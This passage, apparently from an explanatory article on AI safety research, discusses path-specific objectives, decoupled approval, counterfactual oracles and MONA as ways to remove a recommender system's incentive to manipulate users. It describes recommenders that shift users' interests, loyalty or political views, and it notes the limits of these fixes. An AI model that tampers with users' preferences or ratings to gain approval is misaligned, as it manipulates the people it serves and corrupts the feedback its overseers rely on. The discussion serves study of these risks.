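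Farquhar, Carey and Everitt attribute the failure mainly to the copies diverging. A learner moves to users whose interests already reflect other learners' recommendations, so those interests are a poor substitute for the ones users would have had without that learner's influence. Learners also return to the same copy after a full rotation, so rotation weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

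### Choosing what to protect

A designer who wants to remove a particular kind of influence must first specify it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that deciding which variables are delicate, and so need protection, is a complicated ethical decision, and beliefs and preferences are also hard to observe. In their recommender, the mix of users kept changing because loyalty was not one of the protected variables. Decoupled approval does not require the designer to list every form of tampering, but it assumes that tampering changes all ratings equally.

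Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to cause harm. A lock that opens only to a deliberate sequence of movements is stable, but people's political views may be less so. A recommender with no incentive to change someone's views could still radicalize them by recommending the articles that interest them most, if those articles happen to be radicalizing.

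Cutting an influence path can also remove an effect that people want. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that prevents collisions by warning drivers about them. Suppose a driver would crash 80 percent of the time without a warning and 10 percent of the time with one. A counterfactual oracle could still report the 80 percent risk, but its training would not reward wording the warning so that the driver notices it. Under MONA, an overseer who expects a clearer warning to make the driver brake can approve it, so training can still favour the clearer warning.
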